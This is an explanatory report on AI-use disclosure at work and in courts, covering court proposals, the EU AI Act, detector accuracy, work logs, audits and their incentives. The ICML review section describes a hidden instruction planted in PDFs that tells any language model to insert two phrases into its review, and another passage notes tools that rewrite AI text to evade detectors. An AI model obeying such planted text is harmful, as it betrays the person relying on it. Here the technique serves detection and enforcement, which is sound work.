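The Civil Justice Council saw little benefit in making English lawyers declare AI use in their arguments. A named lawyer already takes professional responsibility for them, and AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when someone has used it. A declaration could also prompt more questions and cause delays, and naming the tool might suggest that it shared responsibility for the content.

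The case for declarations is stronger when the document is evidence. A lawyer's argument can be just as good if AI wrote it, but a witness statement is supposed to record what the witness remembers, in the witness's own words. If AI has strengthened or rephrased it, the judge may believe a memory that the witness never had. Checking the statement against outside sources may not reveal this, so the court needs to know how it was prepared. The council therefore proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content of trial witness statements, including by altering or rephrasing the evidence.

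Expert witnesses are a different case because they may properly use AI in their analysis. The council cited a survey of 525 experts in which 20% had used AI in that role, and a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation. It also worried that experts who used AI secretly would have an advantage over the others. It proposed that experts explain any use beyond administrative tasks and name the tools.

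Most respondents to the consultation agreed that lawyers' drafting needed no new rules. According to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), they were more worried about witness statements. The working group recognised, however, that cross-examination and signed statements of truth already address many of the risks. The statement of truth seems the weaker safeguard, because a witness who sincerely adopts an AI system's wording will sign it without hesitation.

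The council's final report, published in October 2026, kept this division. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council made 15 recommendations but rejected any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts whose reports AI had shaped would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. The committee that writes the civil court rules would have to put these recommendations into effect.

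At least one judge has already followed the council's approach, as *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November. But lawyers said in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* that they don't know what counts as "influencing" evidence, and that the word could cover even routine preparation and research. If a solicitor asks a chatbot for useful interview questions, its answer affects what the witness talks about, even if every word of the statement is the witness's own. The interim proposal's list of forbidden changes was narrower but easier to follow.

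None of these court rules directly requires a junior lawyer to tell a senior one about AI use, but a lawyer who has to declare AI use to a judge needs to find out what colleagues did. If Trent Copeland's colleagues in *Lacey* had filed the brief themselves in a court with the Texas rule, they would have had a reason to ask him about the outline. But a lawyer who never asks could make a false declaration in good faith. A court could prevent that by requiring the signer to confirm that they had asked everyone who contributed.

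### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires *deployers* to disclose some uses of AI. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. These duties mostly protect people outside the chain of delegation, so they do little to help a principal find out what a worker has done.

Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, deployers must disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. They must also disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This rule does not cover a private report to a bakery chain, because nobody publishes it. Even a published government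 report like Deloitte's might be exempt, since staff had reviewed the AI output, though not well enough to find all the errors.

More duties apply to high-risk systems, including those intended for choosing among job applicants. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. A deployer that uses one to help make decisions about people, such as job applicants, must tell them. But the Act creates no matching duty for a recruiter to tell the employer about using a chatbot. The 2024 text also set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

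The Act does not make clear who the deployer is when an employee uses a private AI account for work. Writing a work report is professional use, so the exemption for personal activity does not cover it merely because the employee pays for the account. A firm that knows its analysts use private accounts and lets them continue can hardly deny that they do so under its authority. A firm that has banned the practice and enforces the ban can argue that the analyst acted without its authority and is therefore the deployer. The wording supports either reading, so until a court settles the matter, a firm would be unwise to assume that it is not responsible for the use of private accounts. In either case, the Act does not require the analyst to tell the firm.

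### Whether people obey

The best large-scale evidence on compliance comes from academic publishing, where the author resembles the middle agent and the journal the principal. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy on AI, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, and 27 banned it.

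They then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025. Their method compares word patterns across large groups of papers, so it estimates how common AI text is without identifying individual users. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand.

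The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. But the estimated share of AI content in that quarter was still about forty times the disclosure rate, which implies a share of around 17%. He and Bu read this as one disclosure for every forty papers with signs of AI use.

That ratio probably overstates the number of rule-breakers. The method doesn't distinguish using AI to polish some English from having it write whole paragraphs, and not every journal requires authors to report language help. Formulaic technical prose can also be mistaken for AI text. The search covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals ask for the declaration elsewhere, such as in a cover letter that readers never see. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. Even if three quarters of the apparent AI use were exempt or misclassified,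 there would be ten cases of use for every disclosure.

Another of He and Bu's figures suggests that the policies may not have produced the disclosures. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. If journals with and without policies published at similar rates, about 70% of all papers would have appeared in journals with a policy. On this rough comparison, authors under a policy were no more likely to disclose than other authors. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and many of the papers may have been written before then.

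These authors had little reason to comply. Disclosure might make a reviewer suspicious, as He and Bu point out, and a journal that doesn't check will rarely discover an omission. An employer has more power over an analyst than an editor has over an author. But the Deloitte team had training, a company policy and a client that had already shown it was willing to approve AI, and still didn't report the AI use that caused the errors. A principal should therefore treat the absence of a disclosure as very weak evidence that nobody used AI.

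### A disclosure the principal can use

A rule works better if the worker knows exactly what to write. The bakery's analyst could fill in a short entry like this one and attach it to the draft before the partner reads it.

| Field | Analyst's entry | What the partner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Work affected | Site report, draft 3, pages 4 to 6 | Find the passages |
| What the AI did | Supplied daily visitor counts for sites A and C, and shortened the summary | Decide what kind of checking each part needs |
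| Tool and account | ChatGPT, personal account | Find out whether the firm allows it and how it handles data |
| Information entered | Addresses of the sites, and the bakery's planned rent for site C | Tell the bakery if the rent was confidential |
| Checked | Site A's count against the council's pedestrian survey, and the summary against the full text | Rely on these parts, or test a sample |
| Not checked | Site C's count, for which I found no source | Remove the figure or pay for a count |
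| Consent | The bakery's contract requires approval for AI use, and nobody has asked for it | Ask the bakery before sending the report |

The "Not checked" field is the most useful because it lets the partner remove site C's count before the bakery signs a lease based on it. The "Checked" field saves the partner from repeating a comparison that the analyst has already made with a named source. An entry of "reviewed for accuracy" would be much less helpful because it gives the partner nothing to look up.

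Knowing which AI tool the analyst used helps the partner protect confidentiality more than it helps correct the report, since the partner has to check site C's count whichever chatbot supplied it. A company account may keep the bakery's rent figure private, while the terms of a personal account may let the AI company train on it. The partner can't retrieve the figure once the analyst has entered it, but can ask the analyst to delete the conversation and warn the bakery while it is still negotiating.

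The entry needs different details when the AI was used to make a judgement. If a recruiter used a chatbot to choose 6 of 40 applicants, there is no source to check the list against. The recruiter should instead record the criteria given to the chatbot, whether a human read the 34 rejected applications, and which of the chatbot's choices the recruiter changed. If nobody read the rejected applications, the manager can have someone read them before the interviews begin.

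The analyst might need three minutes to complete the entry, which is reasonable for a report that could commit a client to an £80,000 lease but excessive for a routine email. A firm could require the entry only when AI has supplied a fact or a judgement, or has received confidential information. It should also let the analyst write "not checked" without being punished, because an analyst who expects a reprimand will be tempted to write "checked" instead.

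## Detection, work records and audits

An analyst who writes "checked" beside a figure without checking it is counting on nobody investigating. The partner could investigate by running the text through an AI detector, reading the analyst's drafts and other work records, searching the firm's system logs, or having somebody redo part of the work. Reading the report carefully won't reveal AI use, since the consulting managers whom Yang and colleagues tested could not tell which briefs involved ChatGPT.

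### Detectors

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The simplest method, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes, uses a language model to calculate how likely the text's words are, because AI tends to choose likelier words than people do. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, instead uses a neural network trained on human texts and closely matching AI texts. Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. A higher threshold flags fewer human texts by mistake but misses more AI texts.

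The choice of detector matters a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that a principal first set the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram met a 0.5% limit without losing accuracy. BFI's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text.

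The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, written by 99 people before ChatGPT existed. It then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generate 297 passages from a short prompt, and another 297 from a prompt that included five passages by one of the writers and an instruction to imitate their style.

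| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI passages missed, imitated scientific style | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These are good results, but false alarms are still possible despite there being none in 495 passages. Even if the passages were independent, a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.6% would raise no false alarms in a test this size about one time in twenty. Newer AI models have come out since June, so the miss rates may already be out of date.

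Each of Epoch AI's passages was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but office reports often mix the two. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rework 642 abstracts of academic papers. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. When Gemini only rewrote the author's own abstract, Pangram still flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts in their original form. The prompt asked for better prose and at least some changes, which goes further than correcting grammar, so a lighter edit might trigger fewer flags. A partner can't tell from a flag alone whether the analyst had AI improve a paragraph or write it.

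Karr and colleagues then put the texts through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the AI texts afterwards. So a worker who hides AI use is less likely to be caught than one who innocently uses AI to polish a draft.

Even a perfect detector would not show the partner whether anyone had verified the content. Suppose the analyst gets an invented visitor count from a chatbot and types it into a sentence of their own. The analyst also has the chatbot shorten a summary, then compares the result line by line with the original. The detector would probably flag the summary, which is sound, and pass the sentence with the invented count.

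### How many flags are false

How much a principal can trust a flag depends on the share of documents written with AI, called the *base rate*. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 documents with a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text.

| | AI wrote 30% of the documents | AI wrote 5% of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI documents flagged | 270 of 300 | 45 of 50 |
| Human documents flagged | 14 of 700 | 19 of 950 |
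| Share of flags that are false | 14 of 284, about 5% | 19 of 64, about 30% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but false flags make up six times as large a share when AI use is rare, because there are more human documents to flag by mistake and fewer AI documents to catch. If *b* is the share of documents that AI wrote, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are false is

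*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]

Lowering *f* to 0.5% would cut the false share in the right-hand column from about 30% to under 10%.

A principal who is looking for *undisclosed* use also has to set aside the documents whose authors reported using AI. If workers had already disclosed 200 of the 300 AI documents in the left-hand column, the detector would flag 90 of the remaining 100, along with the same 14 human documents. About 13% of the flags left to investigate would then be false, up from 5%, and this share rises as more workers disclose their AI use.

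False alarms also add up for anyone who submits a lot of work. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per document, an employee who writes 20 reports without AI has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes this problem for university applicants, who each submit several essays. It also reports that GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI. An employer who treats every doubtful verdict as a flag therefore loses much of the detector's accuracy.

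Acting only when two detectors agree would reduce false accusations but let more AI text through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labelled the article as AI and GPTZero labelled it as human.

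Testing a document takes seconds, so most of the work is following up on flags. At half an hour each, the 64 flags in the right-hand column would take 32 hours, more than nine of them spent questioning people who did nothing wrong. Uploading a client's report to a detector also sends it to another outside company, which may breach the same confidentiality clause the firm is trying to enforce.

### Drafts, prompts and system logs

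A *process record* is evidence of how somebody made a piece of work. It can include drafts, a word processor's edit history, chatbot prompts and replies, and copies of the sources. The edit history of the bakery's report might show that three paragraphs appeared at once, which would suggest the analyst pasted them in. The saved chat would show whether the visitor count for site C came from the chatbot, and a saved copy of the council's pedestrian survey would show that site A's count had a source.

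These records are especially useful to a worker who is wrongly suspected. Nearly half of the managers in Yang and colleagues' experiment did not believe a truthful statement that a brief was written without AI, but an analyst with a week of drafts can support that statement with evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions always look at the drafting history before acting on a detector's flag, and that they also consider disclosed AI use and the author's explanation.

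Keeping drafts takes little effort if the software saves them automatically. Reading them is slow, so a partner will probably open them only when something looks wrong. The bigger weakness is that the worker controls most of the record. An analyst can retype a chatbot's text by hand, delete the chat, or ask the chatbot for rough drafts to put in the file. An explanation in conversation is harder to fake, because someone who compared three sources can usually say why they rejected two. A forgetful analyst may still explain honest work badly, so a poor explanation is a reason to check the figures but proves nothing by itself.

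The employer's software creates system logs, so the worker can't choose what goes into them. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model staff used and when. With such a log, the partner could search for site C's count and find it in a chatbot's reply. If the count turned out to be invented, the partner could also look for other reports that drew on the same conversation. But the log would not show whether the analyst read the reply properly before copying it or later confirmed the count by telephone.

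Logging everything can be expensive. In finance, firms already have to keep their business messages, and SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, surveyed them for *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026). It found that brokers' storage costs ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million a year, and that 44% of firms had never permanently deleted messages they knew they didn't have to keep. The survey was small and informal, and SIFMA was using it to argue for looser rules. The report also wrongly concludes that large firms, which keep 28 million messages on a typical weekday, may keep more than a trillion a year. Even at 28 million every day, the total would be about 10 billion.

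Logs most often fail because they don't cover the personal devices on which many people use AI for work. If an analyst copies a figure from a chatbot on their phone into the report, the company's chatbot log won't record it, and checking that log may make the partner more confident.

### Doing part of the work again

The fourth method is to have another person repeat the important work behind some of the finished documents, such as tracing each figure to its source. This is the only one of the four that directly tests whether the content is right, and it works regardless of which device the worker used.

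Audits also take the most time. If tracing the figures in a report takes four hours, auditing a tenth of 1,000 reports takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A small sample can easily miss a problem. If 5% of a worker's reports contain a serious error, an auditor who audits ten reports has only a 40% chance of finding at least one bad one, and would need to audit 59 to have a 95% chance.

An audit may find an error too late to prevent harm. An auditor who reviews last month's reports may find the invented count after the bakery has signed the lease. Random audits therefore work mainly by changing what workers do next time, and the firm still needs to check the most consequential reports before sending them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such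 as drafting it.

Repeating a judgement is less conclusive than repeating a calculation. A manager could give the same 40 job applications to a second recruiter who hasn't seen the chatbot's shortlist, then compare the two lists. But two good recruiters will often disagree about the fifth and sixth names, so a difference proves little unless the chatbot's list leaves out someone any recruiter would have interviewed.

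An auditor who only repeats the work may never learn that AI was involved, because correct AI work passes this check. To enforce a disclosure rule, the auditor also has to look at the drafts and logs and ask the worker how they did the work.

### How many documents to audit

A worker who considers only the expected losses will report AI use when reporting it costs less than hiding it, and the firm can raise the cost of hiding it by auditing more work. Let *d* again be what the worker loses by reporting, *a* the share of work that the firm audits, *r* the chance that an audit finds the use, and *s* the sanction, including any loss of trust. The expected cost of silence is *a* × *r* × *s*, so the worker discloses only when

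*ars* > *d*, which means *a* > *d*/(*rs*)

Suppose that disclosing AI use costs the worker the equivalent of £400, that the sanction for hiding it costs the equivalent of £4,000, and that an audit finds hidden use 60% of the time. To make disclosure the cheaper option for the worker, the firm must audit more than 400/(0.6 × 4,000), or 16.7%, of the work. If disclosure costs only £100, the threshold is 4.2%.

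| Cost of disclosing (*d*) | Chance that an audit finds the use (*r*) | Share of work to audit (*a*), with *s* = £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £400 | 60% | More than 16.7% |
| £100 | 60% | More than 4.2% |
| £400 | 30% | More than 33.3% |
| £400 | 10% | No audit rate is enough |

A firm that produces 1,000 reports a year and spends four hours on each audit would save about 500 hours of auditing a year by lowering *d* from £400 to £100. It could lower *d* by giving workers full credit for AI-assisted work that they have checked. In the last row, auditors use a method that seldom finds AI use, such as searching a company log when most people use AI on their phones. Even if the firm audits every report, silence then costs the worker no more on average than disclosure.

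The model is only a rough guide. Workers respond to the audit rate they believe in, which may be far from the real one. Many will disclose AI use even when hiding it would benefit them, and others will hide it out of embarrassment, however likely they are to be caught. Someone who hides AI use in fifty reports also runs a much greater risk than the formula for a single report suggests. With one report in six audited and *r* at 60%, each report has a 10% chance of exposing its author, and the chance of getting through all fifty undetected is about 0.5%.

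The firm does not fully control the sanction either. A court may overturn a dismissal if the firm had no clear rule, and a very harsh sanction gives workers a reason to hide their AI use more carefully, which lowers *r*. The formula also leaves out workers who are wrongly accused after an audit. It covers disclosure but not accuracy, so an analyst who admits that a chatbot supplied a count complies fully even if they never check it. It also assumes that the principal wants to find out about undisclosed AI use.

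### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) carried out an unusually thorough check of whether reviewers were following its rules on language models. Researchers who submit papers to ICML also review other people's. That year, reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Everyone under the ban had chosen it or agreed to accept either policy.

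*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers identified reviews written with language models without relying on text detectors. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to use both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model that had read the file. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers put the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

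ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had broken the ban on AI use. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those under the ban must have been higher. ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 people who had reviewed on behalf of those papers were among the offenders. The 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews lost their places as reviewers.

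In terms of the audit formula, ICML had a 100% audit rate, because it checked every review under the ban, and a penalty most researchers would dread. Its *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that a violation could get their own papers rejected, and the hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Yet 506 people were still caught breaking the ban. They were apparently the most careless violators, since Agarwal and colleagues believe the method may catch only people who paste a model's output straight into the form. A high audit rate deters only workers who know about it, and many of these reviewers probably hadn't heard of the trap or didn't expect anyone to use it.

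The punishment also affected the rejected papers' other authors, some of whom presumably did not know how their colleague had written a review. Some papers had already received a full set of reviews when ICML rejected them, while others lost reviews and needed new reviewers at short notice. Agarwal and colleagues report that some reviewers wrote to accept responsibility. ICML also planned to compare outcomes under the two policies before writing future rules, but the deleted reviews and rejected papers are not evidence that reviewers will behave better next year.

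An employer could use the same method when it supplies the document that the worker has to read, such as a contract to summarise. It would not work for the visitor counts, because the analyst can question the chatbot without giving it any file from the firm. The method also works best under a complete ban. Under ICML's permissive policy, a reviewer was allowed to give a paper to a language model, so the hidden phrases would not have shown that anyone broke the rules.

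### Messages that financial firms did not keep

American brokers and investment advisers must keep certain business messages so that regulators can inspect them. Many of their staff used WhatsApp or text messages on personal phones, which left gaps in the firms' records much like those that personal chatbot accounts leave now. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 16 firms for failing to keep such messages. The firms admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion (SEC, 2022).

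Approved tools had not solved the problem. American Banker's *The WhatsApp record-keeping violations that brought banks $1.8B in fines* reports that Deutsche Bank staff could use a version of WhatsApp that the bank monitored, but they also used unmonitored accounts. Most of the SEC's orders mentioned senior executives among the people sending unrecorded messages. A junior banker whose boss sends work messages from a private account is unlikely to take the rule seriously.

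The SEC penalized every firm in *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) for failing to supervise as well as for missing records. PJT Partners, which had reported itself, paid $600,000, while the next-lowest penalty was $4 million. The SEC credited PJT for coming forward, but the firms differ in size, so self-reporting can't explain the whole gap. A principal could likewise reduce the sanction for any worker who reports hidden AI use before an audit finds it.

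The 2022 settlements required firms to hire compliance consultants to review their procedures (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Charges Sixteen Firms for Recordkeeping Failures*, 2022). *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, a commentary by lawyers in Law360, argues that the penalties made firms keep better records. SIFMA's complaint that firms now keep far too many records is consistent with this, since a firm that fears a fine for a missing message has little reason to delete anything.

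The SEC has since changed its mind. By its count, the previous leadership had brought 95 such actions since the 2022 fiscal year, with $2.3 billion in penalties. The SEC (2026) said in April that these cases had identified no direct harm to investors and were a "misallocation of Commission resources". GRIP's *16 firms rebuffed by SEC in bid to revisit off-channel comms settlements* reports that the Commission still refused to modify 16 firms' settlements because it wanted them to remain final. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that two record-keeping proposals were on the agenda for October, one to clarify or remove the vague test for which messages brokers must keep. Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026) points out that brokerage firms can't relax yet, because FINRA still concentrates on supervision.

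The SEC's criticism also applies to AI logs. A missing log may not have contained anything important, and even a complete one is of little use unless someone checks it for mistakes. But it is difficult to trace harm to messages that nobody kept, which weakens the present Commission's point that the cases identified no direct harm.

### Limits from labour and privacy law

An employer that wants to log AI use may need its workers' agreement. In Germany, staff can elect a works council, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a right of *co-determination* over certain subjects. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* explains that this right goes further than a right to be informed and consulted. The employer generally can't act on those subjects until the council agrees or an arbitration panel decides.

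The Hamburg Labour Court considered how this applies to ChatGPT on 16 January 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24). The employer had published guidelines allowing staff to use generative AI for work through a web browser. According to Littler, a law firm that reports having obtained the decision, employees who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open private accounts at their own expense. The works council for the corporate group asked for an interim injunction, arguing that the employer needed its agreement.

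The court refused. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, it reasoned that the council has a say over rules for workers' conduct in the workplace, but these guidelines only regulated how people did their work. The council also has a say over technical devices for monitoring staff, but the court did not count a private ChatGPT account as one. The employer could not see who was using ChatGPT, when or how, and Yang and colleagues treat this as central to the ruling.

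The guidelines also required staff to label work they produced with AI. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, explains that this did not give the council a right to block the guidelines either, because the tool did not report on employees, who added the labels themselves. A German employer can therefore probably introduce a simple disclosure rule more easily than a log. The ruling does not cover every case, though. It came from a lower court in an interim proceeding, an agreement on browser use already existed, and SKW Schwarz stresses that the answer depends on how a company sets up the tool.

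A company chatbot that stores each employee's prompts is different, because German courts apply the rule on monitoring devices to systems capable of monitoring staff, even if the employer doesn't intend to use them that way. An employer with such a chatbot should expect to negotiate with the works council about who can read the logs, for what purpose and for how long. The Hamburg arrangement avoided that negotiation, but it also left the employer without any logs to read.

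The GDPR sets further limits throughout the European Union, whether or not a company has a works council. Prompts linked to a named employee are personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis for storing them, must tell staff that it does so and may not collect more than its purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because few employees feel free to refuse their boss. Keeping the prompts used for client reports for a year is easier to justify than recording everyone's screen all day.

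In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his private life, partly because its courts had not examined whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. An employer that plans to search AI logs should therefore say so beforehand. The ICML reviewers' behaviour suggests that advance notice also makes deterrence more effective.

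Personal phones are the hardest case because the employer's logs miss them and the employer has the least right to search them. Even without access to the phone, the employer can ask a worker for the chat behind a particular figure, or refuse to send out a figure that has no source.

### Tracing a task from one person to the next

A principal can use logs and audits to check one worker at a time, but a report may pass through a freelancer, an agency and several AI agents before it reaches the client. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for chains in which both people and AI systems delegate work. They argue that, besides splitting a task into parts, delegation should settle at each hand-over who has authority over the work, who is responsible for it, who must account for the result and where each party's role ends.

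They then match the controls to the task. When a result is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check, the delegator needs little trust in whoever does the work. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it calls for a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Tasks that nobody can undo, such as making a trade or sending an external email, need what they call "liability firebreaks". In an office, a firebreak might be a rule that no AI-drafted offer goes to a customer until a named person accepts responsibility for it.

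Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains of delegation. Workers usually carry out a range of instructions without questioning them, and today's AI systems comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. If A gives a task to B and B passes it to C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain because each party forwards it without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to recognise an ambiguous request and either go back to the person who made it or ask a human to confirm. An agent asked for "visitor numbers for site C" would have to ask whether an estimate was acceptable before supplying one.

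For the bakery's report to be traceable, every hand-over would need a short entry recording the task, the person or system that took it on, what they were allowed to do, and who checked the result. If the count for site C proved wrong, the partner could trace it from the report to the analyst, then to the agent, and then to the web page or guess it came from. FINRA warns that the last step may be difficult because an AI agent's long sequence of actions can be hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do, which systems agents can access, and where a person should have to approve the next step.

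The framework is a proposal, and it fits software agents better than people because a program can record each hand-over automatically. An analyst who privately asks a chatbot for a number creates no entry. The trail would end with the analyst's name beside site C's count, so the partner would at least know whom to ask.

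## Why a principal may prefer not to ask

Audits and disclosure forms help only a principal who wants to know how its workers use AI, and some principals are better off not knowing. Suppose the consulting firm charges the bakery chain a fixed price for its report, which would once have taken the analyst 40 hours. The analyst secretly uses a chatbot and finishes in 15, so the firm can sell the other 25 hours to another client. If the partner asks how the analyst finished so quickly, somebody may have to spend ten of those hours checking figures, and the bakery may want a discount. A partner who doesn't ask keeps the saving, can truthfully tell the bakery that they know of no AI use, and can blame the analyst if the report is wrong.

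Ignorance gives the firm less legal protection than the partner may expect. Vicarious liability doesn't depend on what the employer knew. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the firm whose lawyers never asked about AI was still liable. Not asking protects better against an accusation of fraud and damage to the partner's own reputation. It can also save the firm money, because evidence a firm collects about its own mistakes may help others sue it.

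### When looking costs more than it saves

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its staff's wrongdoing, which gives it a reason to supervise them, but it can also discourage supervision. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explained why in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, which lowers the firm's expected liability, but it also makes the remaining wrongdoing more likely to be discovered, which raises that liability. If the second effect is larger, the firm is better off not monitoring at all.

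In their example, five employees of an unmonitored firm each commit a wrong, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the monitored firm still expects to pay 50% more in fines than the unmonitored one.

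The same thing can happen with careless AI use. Suppose unchecked chatbot output puts 20 harmful errors a year into the consulting firm's reports, outsiders discover 10% of them, and each discovered error costs the firm £100,000. Auditing reports after delivery would make analysts careful enough to halve the errors, but it would also raise the share that outsiders discover to 60%. The table excludes the cost of the audits.

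| | Errors that reach clients | Share discovered | Cost of each discovered error | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 20 | 10% | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Audits after delivery | 10 | 60% | £100,000 | £600,000 |
| Audits after delivery, liability cut to a fifth | 10 | 60% | £20,000 | £120,000 |
| Audits before delivery | 10 | 10% | £100,000 | £100,000 |

Auditing after delivery would leave the firm £400,000 worse off even if the auditors worked for nothing. Yet if each error does £100,000 of harm, the audits would spare clients £1 million. In general, let *n* be the number of errors and *p* the share discovered, with a subscript 0 for no audits and 1 for audits. If *L* is the cost of each discovered error and *M* the cost of auditing, the firm audits only when

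*n*₀*p*₀*L* > *n*₁*p*₁*L* + *M*

Audits that halve the errors benefit the firm only if the discovery rate less than doubles, which here means it stays below 20%.

Outsiders can learn what an internal audit finds. Arlen and Kraakman point out that the government can demand a company's records, and that employees may report what they learn. A client who sues can usually demand the relevant files. If the firm finds an invented visitor count in last month's report, it can either tell the bakery and invite a claim, or keep quiet about a figure it now knows to be false, which is much harder to defend as an honest mistake.

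Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, but they think the basic structure of their solution also suits accidents where liability doesn't depend on fault. A consulting firm that has guaranteed its figures is in roughly that position. The problem is worst where outsiders rarely notice errors. If clients found 60% of the errors without an audit, as might happen with legal citations that opposing lawyers look up, audits would cut the firm's expected cost from £1.2 million to £600,000. A visitor count is much harder for a client to check, so a firm that sells such figures has more to lose by auditing them.

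A firm could do better still by announcing audits and never carrying them out. If the analysts believed the announcement, errors would fall to ten while discovery stayed at 10%, and the firm would expect to pay £100,000. But analysts can work this out too, and then the threat no longer deters them. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem, which is a reason to doubt any audit programme that the firm would profit from abandoning.

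### Why audits before delivery are different

Arlen and Kraakman separate measures that make wrongs easier to detect from measures that prevent them without affecting detection. An audit before delivery is mostly the second kind. If the partner deletes an invented count before the report goes out, the bakery suffers no loss and has no grounds to sue. In the example, halving the errors through audits lowers the firm's expected cost from £200,000 to £100,000, so the firm has reason to spend up to £100,000 a year on them without any change in the law.

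That is still far less than the £1 million the audits would save clients, since the firm pays for only one error in ten. The paperwork can also become damaging evidence against the firm, for example if the analyst wrote "not checked" beside a count on a form and the partner sent the report anyway.

### Making it worthwhile to look

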